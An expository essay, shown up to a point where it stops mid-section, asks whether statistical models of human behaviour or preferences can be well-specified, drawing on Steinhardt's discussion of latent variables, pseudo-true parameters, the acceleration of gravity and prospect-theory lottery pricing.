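# Can a model of human behaviour or preferences ever be well-specified?

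## The question and what "well-specified" means

In statistics, a model is well-specified if some setting of its adjustable numbers exactly reproduces the process that generates the data. If no setting does, the model is misspecified. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers all fit models to records of what people choose, but they often care more about what lies behind the choices, such as how much a shopper values a product or what a driver is trying to achieve. The usual guarantee that a good enough fit uncovers the right numbers holds only for well-specified models, so it matters to these researchers whether a model of human behaviour or preferences can ever be well-specified.

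The question in this form comes from a discussion among AI safety researchers. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Jacob Steinhardt observes that machine learning is very good at predicting what appears in its training data, such as image labels, but that its performance can quickly break down on quantities that never appear there. These unobserved quantities are called latent variables, and his examples are the scientific theory behind an observation, the effect of an untried policy, and the goals of an expert driver whose actions a computer has recorded. Human values are also a latent variable for an AI system that has to learn them from human behaviour. A follow-up post by Steinhardt and Evans discusses the best-known method for this, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's preferences from its actions.

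A reader commenting on Steinhardt's post asked whether a model of human behaviour or preferences can ever be well-specified. The reader suspected that perfect accuracy would require a model of every neuron in a person's brain, which is more than any realistic AI could store. Steinhardt holds that a misspecified model has no meaningful "true" parameter value, so the reader asked what there is to learn about preferences if no well-specified model is feasible. The reader also asked whether one could perhaps call the best-performing value the true one, much as someone who knows only Newton's physics can meaningfully say that gravity at the Earth's surface is 9.8 metres per second squared.

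### What has to match what

Suppose a researcher records features of a situation, x, and what a person then does, y. The data-generating process is whatever actually turns situations into actions. Statisticians describe it as a probability distribution, in which p(y | x) is the chance of action y in situation x. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) explains that in an experiment this distribution depends on the pool of participants, the incentives and the procedures, so putting the same questions to other participants creates a second process. "Human behaviour" therefore has no single data-generating process for a model to match, and a claim that a model is well-specified needs to state a population and a set of situations.

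A model is a family of such distributions, one for each setting of its parameters, for which the usual symbol is θ. It is well-specified when

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y, \text{ at some single value of } \theta.$$

A model is well-specified only if a single value of θ works for every input. For example, a model might set the chance that a commuter carries an umbrella equal to θ times the forecast chance of rain. If commuters carry umbrellas on 10 percent of the days with a 20 percent forecast and on 60 percent of the days with a 60 percent forecast, then θ has to be 0.5 for the first group of days and 1 for the second. No single value fits both, so the model is misspecified, and more data will not fix it. More data does fix overfitting, which happens when a model fits noise because it has too little data for its complexity.

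Steinhardt's reason for caring about the definition is what happens to estimation on either side of it. For a well-specified model, choosing θ to maximise predictive accuracy leads, as the data grow and under some technical conditions, to the value at which model and process agree. For a misspecified model the same procedure typically still settles on a number, which statisticians call the pseudo-true value, but Steinhardt finds it unclear what it would mean for that number to be correct. It may predict badly in settings unlike those in the data. It may also predict well for reasons that have nothing to do with causes, and here he cites the correlation between margarine consumption and the divorce rate. (The example is a little unfortunate, since that correlation looks like plain coincidence and nobody expects it to last. A correlation that arose from a common cause would have made the point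 better.)

People who fit models professionally mostly assume that their models are misspecified. Shalizi (2026), in the notebook entry *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, thinks it obvious that there are very few situations in which we should believe our models well-specified. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, collected 36 papers from the *American Economic Review* that used the generalized method of moments or a related method, which chooses parameters so that certain averages in the model match those in the data. In 22 of the papers, there were more averages to match than were needed to determine the parameters, so researchers could have used the extra ones to test for misspecification. Only 3 papers reported the standard formal test for this. Andrews and colleagues consider the omission reasonable for researchers who assume that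 any model they can fit to data is almost certainly wrong and who want the least bad answer.

### A fair coin has a perfect model

A well-specified model has to get the probabilities right, but it doesn't have to predict each act. The worry about neurons confuses the two. For a fair coin, the model "heads with probability θ" is well-specified because θ = 0.5 matches the process exactly, even though it doesn't help anyone call the next toss. People can be like this too. Suppose someone drinks tea on seven mornings out of ten and coffee on the rest, with no pattern in anything on record. A model that gives tea a probability of 0.7 is then well-specified, but anyone who uses it to bet on tea every morning will lose three times in ten.

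The part of the error that survives even in a perfect model is the irreducible error. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define it as the expected error of the ideal prediction rule, meaning the best rule that uses only the given features. Score the coin by squared error, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, and the ideal forecast of 0.5 misses by 0.5 every time, for an irreducible error of 0.25. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, use a textbook identity to separate this part from the rest. For a prediction rule f̂,

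$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])^2\big].$$

The variance term, or irreducible error, measures how much people with the same recorded features differ from one another. No algorithm using only those features can reduce it. The last term, which Lundberg and colleagues call learning error, measures how far the predictions are from the true average in each such group. Simulating every neuron would be an attempt to reduce the variance term, but a model can be well-specified however large that term is.

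Getting the averages right is not quite enough for a model to be well-specified. Einsiedler distinguishes a theory that predicts one representative person's answer from a theory that predicts the spread of answers across a population. The distinction disappears for a yes-or-no choice, because the average fixes the whole distribution. But when people name prices for a lottery ticket, a model can get every average right and still be misspecified, because the real answers vary more than the model allows.

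In *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) asked online workers to make up strings of eight coin flips that would pass for real ones. Workers had 30 seconds per string, to keep them from flipping an actual coin, and their payment depended on the string not being recognisably human. Excluding participants who kept entering the same string left 21,975 strings from 471 people. These strings were not quite random. People switched sides on 52.68 percent of flips, compared with the 50 percent expected from a fair coin, and they followed tails, heads, tails with heads about 60 percent of the time.

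In the later version of the work, Fudenberg and colleagues predicted the eighth flip from the first seven. They estimated the best achievable error at 0.2441, against 0.25 for blind guessing, so any given flip remained nearly as hard to predict as a coin's. They calculated this estimate from 128 frequencies, one for each possible run of seven flips. These frequencies come close to the true distribution of the eighth flip in this pool of people, and finding them didn't require knowing how people's minds produced the flips.

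### What the record leaves out

"Irreducible" describes people and the record together, not people alone. A coin is a clearer example of this than any person, because physicists have a good account of coins. On the standard account, a flip is deterministic, and the apparent chance comes from small variations in the starting position, force and spin that nobody records.

In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) had 48 people flip coins a total of 350,757 times, mostly on video. Heads came up in 50.0 percent of the flips. Whether the fair-coin model is well-specified for these flips depends on what x includes. If x records only that somebody flipped a coin, the model fits. But the coins landed on the side they started from 50.8 percent of the time, close to the 51 percent that an earlier physical model had predicted from the slight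 wobble of a hand-flipped coin, so the fair-coin model is misspecified once x includes the starting side. A model with one same-side probability for everybody fixes this, but it becomes misspecified in turn when x also includes who flipped the coin. Individual same-side shares ranged from 48.7 to 60.1 percent, and the differences between people were substantial, although chance explains some of that spread. The order of the flips also helps predict the results, because each flip started from the side on which the last had landed, which made each result slightly more likely than not to repeat.

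The features missing from models of human lives are messier. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from a long-running study of American children. Hundreds of researchers had already used the study's data in a contest to predict life outcomes, including school grades at age fifteen, from 12,942 features recorded up to age nine. The best entry for grades scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means always predicting the average and 1 means perfect prediction. The interviews revealed some of the reasons for the errors. A boy whom the paper calls Charles had a grade average of 1.75, but the algorithm had predicted 3.15. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the family dining room to the basement, where he often played video games during school. His mother noticed and ended the arrangement, and his grades recovered. The algorithm's data stopped at age nine, so it could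 not have included the move to the basement.

A score of 0.19 does not prove that the models were badly wrong, because a model could give the exact distribution of grades for children with those features and still score low. It does not prove that the models were right either. The contestants had only 2,121 children to train on, so learning error may have lowered the score, and the score alone is not enough to separate learning error from irreducible error.

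Yan and Rahal (2024) dislike the vocabulary altogether, arguing in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that claims of irreducibility are "entirely conditional on information sets". They distinguish randomness that no research could ever model from error due to unmeasured or badly measured features, and they think it impossible to know at any given time how much of the present error is of each kind. They worry that pessimism about prediction may be premature. Specification also depends on the information set, since a model can be well-specified for a thin record of behaviour and misspecified for a richer one. A researcher can therefore make the standard easier to meet by recording less.

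### A table that is always right

In fact, once the record is fixed and finite, a well-specified model is trivial to write down. List every combination of features that can occur, and give each its own free probability. For a yes-or-no action,

$$p_\theta(y = 1 \mid x) = \theta_x .$$

If each θ_x equals the true probability in that situation, the model matches exactly, whatever people are like. Such a model is a lookup table, like the 128 frequencies for the imitation coin flips. The observations must be independent draws, meaning that one answer influences the next only through the recorded features, and the probabilities must stay constant during data collection. People who remember their last answer or get bored violate these conditions. The analyst can add the last answer to the features, but that makes the table larger.

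The table grows fast as features are added. Twenty yes-or-no features make 2^20 combinations, or about a million rows, and fifty make about 10^15. Each row needs roughly a hundred observations to estimate a probability near one half with a standard error of five percentage points. The fifty-feature table therefore needs about 10^17 observations, or some fourteen million answers from every person alive. The coin strings were manageable because seven flips make only 128 rows, with about 170 strings for each. In the contest to predict school grades, with 12,942 features and 2,121 children, almost every child would have had their own row.

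Fudenberg and colleagues note that their table approximates the best achievable accuracy only when the data set is large relative to the number of distinct feature combinations. With less data, the analyst has to assume something about how outcomes in similar situations resemble one another. Any such assumption makes the model smaller by ruling out some distributions, and the true distribution may well be among them, which is why Fudenberg and colleagues expect most sets of models to be "at least slightly misspecified".

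A well-specified model of behaviour exists for any finite record, if the draws are independent and the model can be any size. But the reader's first question was about a "tractable" model, and it is much harder to say whether a well-specified model can be small enough to store, to estimate from data people could really collect, and to use.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) identifies a gap in a claimed proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is computationally intractable. The informal statement concerns a distribution of situations paired with human behaviours, but the proof needs that distribution to be arbitrary, meaning any distribution a computer can sample from efficiently. Human behaviour is one particular distribution, presumably with a great deal of structure, so a worst-case result does not carry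 over to it. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that such learning is tractable, but sees fundamental barriers to this style of proof. That seems to leave the question to evidence about how much structure a given piece of human behaviour has.

### Fitting the choices and misreading the chooser

The lookup table also shows why the definition is unsatisfying, since a table of probabilities contains no preferences. To infer preferences from choices, a researcher has to assume how the two are connected, and that assumption can be false even when the table fits the choices perfectly.

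This example is adapted from one of Steinhardt's. On many randomly chosen days, a kiosk owner records whether one customer is wearing a sun hat and whether that customer buys a cold or hot drink, but doesn't record the temperature. The weather affects which drink customers want. Whether or not they wear a hat, 80 percent buy a cold drink on warm days and 30 percent do on cool days. Hats are more common in warm weather, and 80 percent of the hat-wearers in the records came on warm days, compared with 20 percent of those without hats. So 70 percent of hat-wearers bought a cold drink (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), compared with 40 percent of the others.

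A table with two cells, 0.7 and 0.4, matches this process exactly. Suppose the owner converts these shares into utilities by taking the logarithm of the odds, a common method. The utility of a cold drink over a hot one is then +0.85 for people who wear hats and −0.41 for people who don't, and the owner concludes that hat-wearers have a stronger taste for cold drinks. If he hands out free hats on a cool day and stocks up for 70 percent cold sales, cold drinks will make up only 30 percent of his sales. Steinhardt notes that leaving out temperature can cause other errors in a less flexible model. The fit may overstate the uncertainty in the utilities, or push the utilities of the two drinks closer together so that chance can more easily change the choice.

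Andrews and colleagues distinguish two kinds of misspecification. A model is statistically misspecified when none of its parameter settings fits the distribution of the observed data. It is econometrically misspecified when it links the data wrongly to the quantity of interest. People outside economics might prefer to call this second kind substantive misspecification. A statistically misspecified model is also substantively misspecified, but a model can be substantively misspecified and still fit the data, as the kiosk owner's did. He could have found his error by recording the temperature or experimenting with the hats, but not by taking more notes on hats and drinks.

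Andrews and colleagues add a caution that bears on the reader's second worry. When a preference parameter has no definition outside a specific functional form, they write, "it makes little sense to contemplate" a true value for it outside the model. The +0.85 is such a parameter, because it is a number inside one formula. The share of cold drinks that the kiosk would sell on a cool day with free hats, however, is a definite quantity whatever model anybody uses, and a model can be right or wrong about it. Steinhardt allows that a person's actual utility function might be meaningful even when the model around it is misspecified, although he warns that calling a variable "the utility function" does not make it one, and that a person's preferences may not be something a utility function can represent.

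The reader's worries become three questions that apply to any model, whether of a falling stone or a person. Could some manageable version of the model match the distribution of outcomes given the recorded features? Does the quantity of interest have a true value outside the model? If the model is misspecified, how far can we trust the best-fitting value?

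## The acceleration of gravity: when a wrong model gives a useful number

The reader's example is a good first case because physicists know exactly how the simple model of gravity is wrong. In that model, an object dropped from rest falls ½gt² metres in t seconds, where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared everywhere.

No single value of g is right everywhere on Earth. Gravity is weakest at the equator, because the Earth's rotation offsets some of it there and the Earth's bulge puts the surface farther from the centre. AHRS's *World Geodetic System (1984)*, part of the documentation for a navigation software library, gives 9.7803 at the equator and 9.8107 at a latitude of 50 degrees. ProofWiki's *Definition:Local Gravitational Constant/Values* lists 9.8321 for the North Pole. The range from equator to pole is about 0.05, or half of one percent. Gravity also weakens with the square of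 the distance from the Earth's centre, so at 10 kilometres up, where airliners cruise, it is about 0.03 lower than on the ground.

The model with a constant g is therefore misspecified, and precise enough instruments would show it. But the best-fitting value hardly depends on where the measurements come from. Measurements spread evenly over the globe average about 9.798, those made only in London about 9.812, and those made only at the equator about 9.780. All three round to 9.8. A stone dropped from 20 metres takes about two seconds to land, and that time differs by five thousandths of a second between the equator and the pole. The variation in g does matter for some uses. A pendulum clock that keeps perfect time in London would lose more than two minutes a day at the equator.

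Physicists can also explain what 9.8 approximates. Newton's law of gravitation, applied to a rotating and slightly flattened Earth, leads to a formula for gravity at latitude φ,

$$g(\varphi) = g_e\,\frac{1+k\sin^2\varphi}{\sqrt{1-e^2\sin^2\varphi}},$$

where g_e is the value at the equator, e measures how flattened the Earth is, and k depends on how much stronger gravity is at the poles. So 9.8 is a rounded average of something that varies slowly, and a physicist knows in advance where it will fail. At the height of the International Space Station, about 400 kilometres up, the figure is closer to 8.7. The formula is not exact either, because it treats the Earth as a smooth ellipsoid and ignores mountains and dense rock. Newton's theory is itself an approximation to general relativity, although the correction at the Earth's surface is less than one part in a billion. Nobody had to reach the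 end of this chain before 9.8 became useful.

An object dropped at a given spot has a true acceleration that does not depend on the constant-g model. Anywhere on the Earth's surface, 9.8 m/s² is within about 0.3 percent of that value.

### A straight line through a curve

Steinhardt's post contains an example where the best-fitting value is much less useful. The true relationship between x and y is a curve, and the researcher fits a straight line to it. Suppose the curve is y = x² and the data have no noise at all. The least-squares line, which makes the average squared error as small as possible, has slope

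$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the covariance is 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12 and the variance is also 1/12, so the slope is 1. If x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, the same calculation gives a slope of 3. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the slope is 0, and the researcher might conclude that x is unrelated to y.

The line can fit very well within the range it was fitted to. Between 0 and 1 it accounts for 94 percent of the variance in y and is never off by more than 1/6. But at x = 2 it predicts 1.83, and the true value is 4. More data from between 0 and 1 would only pin down the slope of 1 more precisely. The problem, as Steinhardt points out, is that the best line differs from one setting to another.

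The slope of 1 still has a meaning. Andrews and colleagues cite Yitzhaki's result that a least-squares slope is always a weighted average of the true curve's local slopes. The curve y = x² has local slope 2x, which rises from 0 to 2 between x = 0 and x = 1 and averages 1. So the fitted slope is an average in much the same way that 9.8 is. But local gravity varies by half a percent over the Earth's surface, so an average is close to every local value, wherever the measurements are taken. The local slope of the curve goes from 0 to 4 between x = 0 and x = 2, so an average can be far from the slope at a given point.

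### Where the estimates go

To treat such cases in general, statisticians need a measure of how far a model's distribution is from the true one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where the average is over situations x and outcomes y as often as they occur in the data-generating process. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Since θ appears only in the denominator, the value of θ that minimises the divergence is the one that maximises the average of log p_θ(y | x). Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model, maximises that same average within the sample. As the sample grows, the estimate therefore settles on the θ with the smallest divergence, and this is the pseudo-true value. For a line with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, minimising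 the divergence is the same as minimising squared error, so the slopes 1 and 3 are both pseudo-true values.

Because of the average over x, the pseudo-true value depends on which values of x are common in the data. In the earlier umbrella model, θ had to be 0.5 on days with a 20 percent forecast and 1 on days with a 60 percent forecast. If the two kinds of day are equally common, the pseudo-true value is 0.92. If nine days in ten have the 20 percent forecast, it is 0.66. A dry season could therefore lower the estimate by more than a quarter even if no commuter changed their habits. Anyone who read θ as "how much commuters dislike getting wet" would wrongly report that their tastes had changed.

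Bayesian methods give the same result. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which is a probability for each value of θ, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when no value of θ is right, the posterior in large samples is confined, under certain conditions, to a set of values called the asymptotic carrier. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) explains that these are the values that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and that for many well-behaved distributions there is only one. A Bayesian who fits the straight line to data between 0 and 1 will become arbitrarily certain that the slope is 1 as the data grow, so a narrow posterior is not evidence that the model is right.

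When several values are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Berk gives an example, and a fair coin can show how it happens. Suppose somebody considers only two possibilities, that the coin lands heads 25 percent of the time or 75 percent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75 percent by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 flips, heads and tails typically differ by about 80, so the odds are about 10^38 to 1 in favour of one of two wrong answers. Because heads and tails keep overtaking each other, this person will go on switching between near-certainty of one answer and near-certainty of the other.

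One commenter on Steinhardt's post objected that a capable AI would notice that a line fits a parabola badly and try other curves until one appeared well-specified. That is right about the parabola. With enough data between 0 and 1, the line is visibly too low at the ends and too high in the middle. But trying more candidates helps only if the truth, or something very close to it, is among them. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result about posteriors to models with infinitely many parameters, where the posterior still gathers around the candidates nearest to the truth. Searching this way also wouldn't reveal the problem with a model that fits the data and is only substantively misspecified, like the kiosk owner's.

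*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) analyses a further complication, which arises when the learner's own actions affect the data. For example, a shopkeeper might fit a straight line to a curved relationship between price and sales, then use the line to choose a price. That price determines which part of the curve the next sales come from, which changes the best-fitting line and so the next price. Berk's result describes where the shopkeeper's beliefs end up if prices settle, but it doesn't show that prices will settle.

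Most people who fit models by maximum likelihood rely on results by the economist Halbert White. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that the estimate converges to a well-defined limit even when the model is wrong, and that this limit may or may not be the quantity the researcher cares about. He also showed that the standard tests are invalid in that case, and he supplied replacements. For a large sample of n observations, the variance of the estimate is approximately

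$$\frac{1}{n}\,A^{-1}BA^{-1}.$$

A measures how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value, and B measures how much the slope of the fit at that value varies between observations. In a well-specified model A equals B, so the expression simplifies to the textbook formula, A⁻¹/n. In a misspecified model they generally differ, so a researcher can test the model by comparing them. Economists call the longer expression the sandwich formula because B sits between two copies of A⁻¹.

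White's formula gives the correct precision for an estimate of the pseudo-true value. Suppose two researchers study the same curve, one with 10,000 points between 0 and 1 and the other with 10,000 points between 1 and 2. For both, the textbook standard error of the slope is 0.0026, while White's formula gives the correct figure of 0.0032. Both do the statistics properly, but the first reports a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.006, and the second reports one from 2.994 to 3.006.

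### Different weights, different answers

Two researchers can get different answers from the same data and the same misspecified model if they weight the data differently. Suppose a city council wants to know how many extra bus trips per year the average resident would take with a free pass. Five promotions each persuaded a different mix of residents to take a pass, and nobody recorded who they were. Each promotion was so large that sampling error is negligible. The estimated effects were 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 extra trips. If the pass affected everyone equally, all five estimates would be the same and the weights would not matter. Because the estimates differ, the answer depends on the weights. Equal weights give 15, but a researcher who trusts the 25-trip promotion more than the others will get a higher number.

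In the survey of 36 papers described earlier, Andrews and colleagues found that economists often make such choices. Among the 22 papers with more averages to match than they needed, 14 reported no results using the weights that would give the most precise estimates if the model were right. In seven papers, the researchers chose the weights by hand. A study of mammograms, for instance, gave more weight to patients close to 40, the age at which screening rates jump. In six papers, the researchers weighted every average equally, which makes the answer depend on whether they measure money in dollars or in thousands of dollars.

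Andrews and colleagues think it can be reasonable to choose weights this way, provided that researchers explain what they are estimating and why. They worry, however, that it gives a dishonest researcher room to manoeuvre, and they show how to measure that room. The J-statistic measures how badly a model misses the averages it is supposed to match, even at its best-fitting value. Economists normally use it to test whether the model is exactly right. Andrews and colleagues prove that it also measures the range of answers a researcher can get by changing the weights. If the most precise estimate is θ̂, with standard error σ̂, and the researcher will accept a standard error up to √(1 + τ²) times as large, the available estimates fill the interval

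$$\hat\theta \pm \tau\sqrt{J}\,\hat\sigma.$$

Suppose J is 9 and the researcher accepts a variance 10 percent above the minimum, so that τ² is 0.1. Changing the weights can then move the estimate by up to 0.95 standard errors in either direction, while the standard error grows by only 5 percent. If there is no limit on the weights and J exceeds about 3.84, then for any hypothesis there are weights with which a test would reject it at the usual 5 percent level. These are large-sample results, and they assume that the misspecification is about as large as the sampling error. Andrews and colleagues think this assumption is realistic for many economic applications, and they recommend that researchers report J even if they don't want to test whether the model is exactly right.

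### When may a decision-maker use the pseudo-true value?

The council still has to decide what to do about the passes. It would be convenient to treat the pseudo-true value of 15 as the true average effect. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) ask in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* when a rational decision-maker could do so.

Their analysis needs a quantity that is well-defined even if the model is wrong. The average number of extra trips qualifies, because it concerns what residents would do. A preference parameter that exists only inside one formula does not. To concentrate on misspecification, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson also assume that the decision-maker has unlimited data and so knows the distribution of the data exactly. In their setting the model implies Y = Xθ, where Y and X are known from the data and θ is the quantity of interest. The truth is

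$$Y = X\theta + \eta,$$

where η is the error due to misspecification. For the buses, Y is the list of five effects, X is a column of ones, and η contains the five gaps between those effects and the true average. If nothing at all restricts η, then every value of θ is compatible with every possible data set and the council has learned nothing.

The decision-maker is a Bayesian with a prior about both θ and η. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson first work out which priors make it sensible to summarise the data by the weighted distance between Y and Xθ, which the usual estimators minimise. Under some side conditions, including that the errors average zero, these are the priors that depend only on the overall size of η and not its direction. With equal weights, a decision-maker with such a prior would think two cases equally likely: one promotion is off by 10 trips and the others are exact, or four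 are off by 5 and one is exact. The squared errors add up to 100 in both cases.

This does not yet justify acting as if 15 were the true value, because such a decision-maker will usually remain uncertain about θ even with unlimited data. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson show that the uncertainty disappears if the prior also treats misspecification as vanishingly small and has thin tails, meaning that, like a normal distribution, it gives very little probability to errors much larger than expected. The posterior then concentrates on the pseudo-true value, and for a broad class of decisions the best choice approaches the one that would be best if that value were true.

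In the bus example, suppose the council initially believed that each promotion's error was normal with a standard deviation of 0.1 trips, and had no strong views about θ. After seeing 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, it would be 95 percent sure that the true average lies within 0.09 of 15. It would be as confident as if the promotions had all agreed, even though they differ by as much as 20 trips. Equating the true value with the pseudo-true value assumes that the misspecification is as small as the data allow, even after the data have shown that the model is badly wrong.

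Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson call the result fragile. If the council had put a one-in-a-million probability on another prior that allowed for larger errors, the five results would have been so improbable under the original prior that almost all the weight would have shifted to the alternative, leaving the council with the alternative's greater uncertainty. More generally, when the model does not fit exactly, mixing in any fixed prior that rules nothing out, however small its share, prevents the posterior from concentrating in the limit. Thick tails also prevent this. With a t-distribution in place of the normal, the posterior stays spread out even as the expected misspecification shrinks to zero, and the spread is wider the worse the model fits.

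Misspecification undermines certainty about the true value, but some decisions do not need that certainty. In one of the paper's examples, a government sets a subsidy, and its loss grows with the square of the distance between the subsidy and the true average effect. With a normal prior for the errors and no strong views about θ, the best subsidy equals the pseudo-true value, however large the expected misspecification is. But if overshooting is far worse than undershooting, the government has to know how far the pseudo-true value might be from the true effect.

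Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson therefore offer a confidence interval for the true value,

$$\theta_W \pm t^{*}\sqrt{\frac{J}{k-p}}\;\sigma,$$

where θ_W is the pseudo-true value, k is the number of averages to match and p is the number of parameters. J is here the squared misfit that remains with unlimited data, σ depends on how sharply the misfit grows as θ moves away from θ_W, and t* is a critical value from the t-distribution with k − p degrees of freedom. For the buses, J is 250, k − p is 4 and σ is 1/√5, so the 95 percent interval is 15 ± 9.8. If the promotions had given 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17, the pseudo-true value would still be 15, but the interval would be 15 ± 2.0. This is the ordinary interval for the mean of five measurements, except that the differences between promotions take the place of random noise.

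An alternative is to set an upper limit on the total squared error and keep every θ that stays within it. Strangely, the range of θ then gets narrower as the fit gets worse. With a limit of 260, the five widely scattered results give 15 ± 1.4, while the five similar ones give 15 ± 7.1. In the scattered results, disagreement among the promotions accounts for nearly all the permitted error, so hardly any is left for an error they all share.

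The interval that widens is more sensible, but its guarantee holds on average. Before seeing the data, anyone whose prior is in the class thinks the interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value. The guarantee also depends heavily on the assumption that the error is equally likely to be in any direction. If every promotion mainly attracted people who already lived next to a bus stop, all five effects could be 10 trips too high. They would agree perfectly, J would be zero and the interval would shrink to a single wrong number. The method also needs more averages than parameters. The kiosk owner had two shares and two utilities, so his model fitted perfectly whatever the customers were thinking, and he could not have computed an interval.

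### Predicting well in situations nobody has seen

Steinhardt proposes a different standard, which avoids asking whether a parameter value is true. A value is good if it leads to good predictions across many counterfactual situations, meaning ones that could arise, not just those that produced the data. By this standard, 9.8 is a good value for dropped stones anywhere on the Earth's surface, but the slope of 1 is a bad value for anyone who wants predictions beyond x = 1.

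No other slope would do much better over a wide range, so the commenter who complained that choosing a different parameter value could not solve problems of this sort was right about the line. Steinhardt's standard is still useful there, because it gives a reason to reject the line altogether. It also shows why the reader's suggestion of calling the best-performing value "true" is incomplete, since it doesn't specify the situations in which the value performs best. The reader's example is persuasive because the best-performing value for gravity hardly depends on the situation.

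A good model of preferences has to get right every feature of a person's utility function that could lead to a particular action in some possible situation. Steinhardt mentions timber auctions, where the designer needs to understand what bidders want in order to predict how they would bid under different rules. A model might predict bids under the current rules because it describes the bidders' values correctly, or because it captures habits that those rules happen to encourage, and only changing the rules would show which.

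Steinhardt himself raises the obvious objection that nobody has data from situations that have not happened. He admits that it is unclear how to train a model for counterfactual performance, and claims only that the standard defines a good goal. Another commenter could not see how counterfactuals get around misspecification, since researchers interested in counterfactual outcomes have to worry about the specification of the model, among other things. This criticism of counterfactual reasoning as a method seems right to me.

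 It does less damage to the standard, because researchers can sometimes bring about the situations they want to know about.

An auctioneer, for example, could try new rules on a few lots. A third commenter suggested that the underlying problem is data that are plentiful but not rich enough. This fits the example of the curve, where a hundred points spread between 0 and 2 reveal more about its shape than a million between 0 and 1. Steinhardt also sees some promise in conversation, because a questioner can ask what someone would do in a hypothetical situation. However, what people say they would do may differ from what they would actually do.

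These checks are easy for gravity. To test whether 9.8 m/s² holds elsewhere, one can take a pendulum clock to the equator and measure how much time it loses. Checks on preferences are harder to arrange, since people may treat a trial auction differently from a real one. Steinhardt and Evans also describe a smoker whose values no counterfactual data would reveal.

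## Pricing lotteries: how close a simple model can come

Preferences over gambles are easier to test than most because an experimenter can fully describe a gamble in one line. A typical question offers a lottery, such as a 10 percent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and asks for the smallest sure payment the participant would rather have. This sum, which economists call the certainty equivalent, is in effect the participant's price for the lottery. A model's only inputs are two prizes and a probability, so researchers can put the same few lotteries to many people and estimate how well the best possible model would predict their answers. They can then see how far a simple theory falls short of that model.

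### Two formulas for one lottery

The older theory is expected utility. It gives each sum of money z a utility v(z), values a lottery by its average utility, and sets the price at the sure sum that has the same utility. For a lottery that pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise,

$$\text{price} = v^{-1}\big(p\,v(z_1) + (1-p)\,v(z_2)\big).$$

A common choice of utility function is v(z) = z^α. If α is 1, the price equals the lottery's average payout. If α is below 1, each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, so the price falls below the average payout. This is how the theory represents dislike of risk. With α = 0.8, a 10 percent chance of $100 is worth 100 × 0.1^(1/0.8), or $5.62, and a 90 percent chance is worth $87.66.

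Cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, replaces the probability p with a decision weight w(p). In one popular version,

$$\text{price} = v^{-1}\big(w(p)\,v(z_1) + (1-w(p))\,v(z_2)\big), \qquad w(p)=\frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}}.$$

When γ is below 1, small chances generally count for more than their probability and large chances for less. The parameter δ raises or lowers all the weights together. When γ and δ are both 1, w(p) is p and the formula reduces to expected utility. For losses, the theory uses a separate exponent, β.

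In an experiment with students in Zurich, the best-fitting values were roughly α = 0.8, δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5. With those values, a 10 percent chance has a weight of 0.23 and a 90 percent chance has a weight of 0.73. The price of the long shot rises to $16, more than its average payout, and the price of the 90 percent chance of $100 falls to $67.

Expected utility with a power function cannot produce both prices. An α of 1.26 gives $16 for the long shot but $92 for the near-certain prize. An α of 0.27 gives $67 for the near-certain prize but two cents for the long shot. A utility function of another shape could match these two prices, but no utility function can match some other patterns of choice. For example, many people would rather have $3,000 for sure than an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. If v is the utility function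 and the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference means that v(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × v(4,000). Dividing both sides by four makes 0.25 × v(3,000) greater than 0.2 × v(4,000), which contradicts the second preference.

Prospect theory with the Zurich values reproduces this pattern. The weight on an 80 percent chance is 0.64 times the weight on certainty, while the weight on a 20 percent chance is 0.91 times the weight on a 25 percent chance. The theory therefore predicts that people will choose the smaller, certain prize in the first choice and the larger, riskier prize in the second.

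### Measuring completeness

Even a perfect model will make large errors here, because different people name different prices for the same lottery. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, therefore compare a theory's error with two benchmarks. One is the error of a naive rule, and the other is the irreducible error, which they estimate with a lookup table. They define

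$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{irreducible}}}.$$

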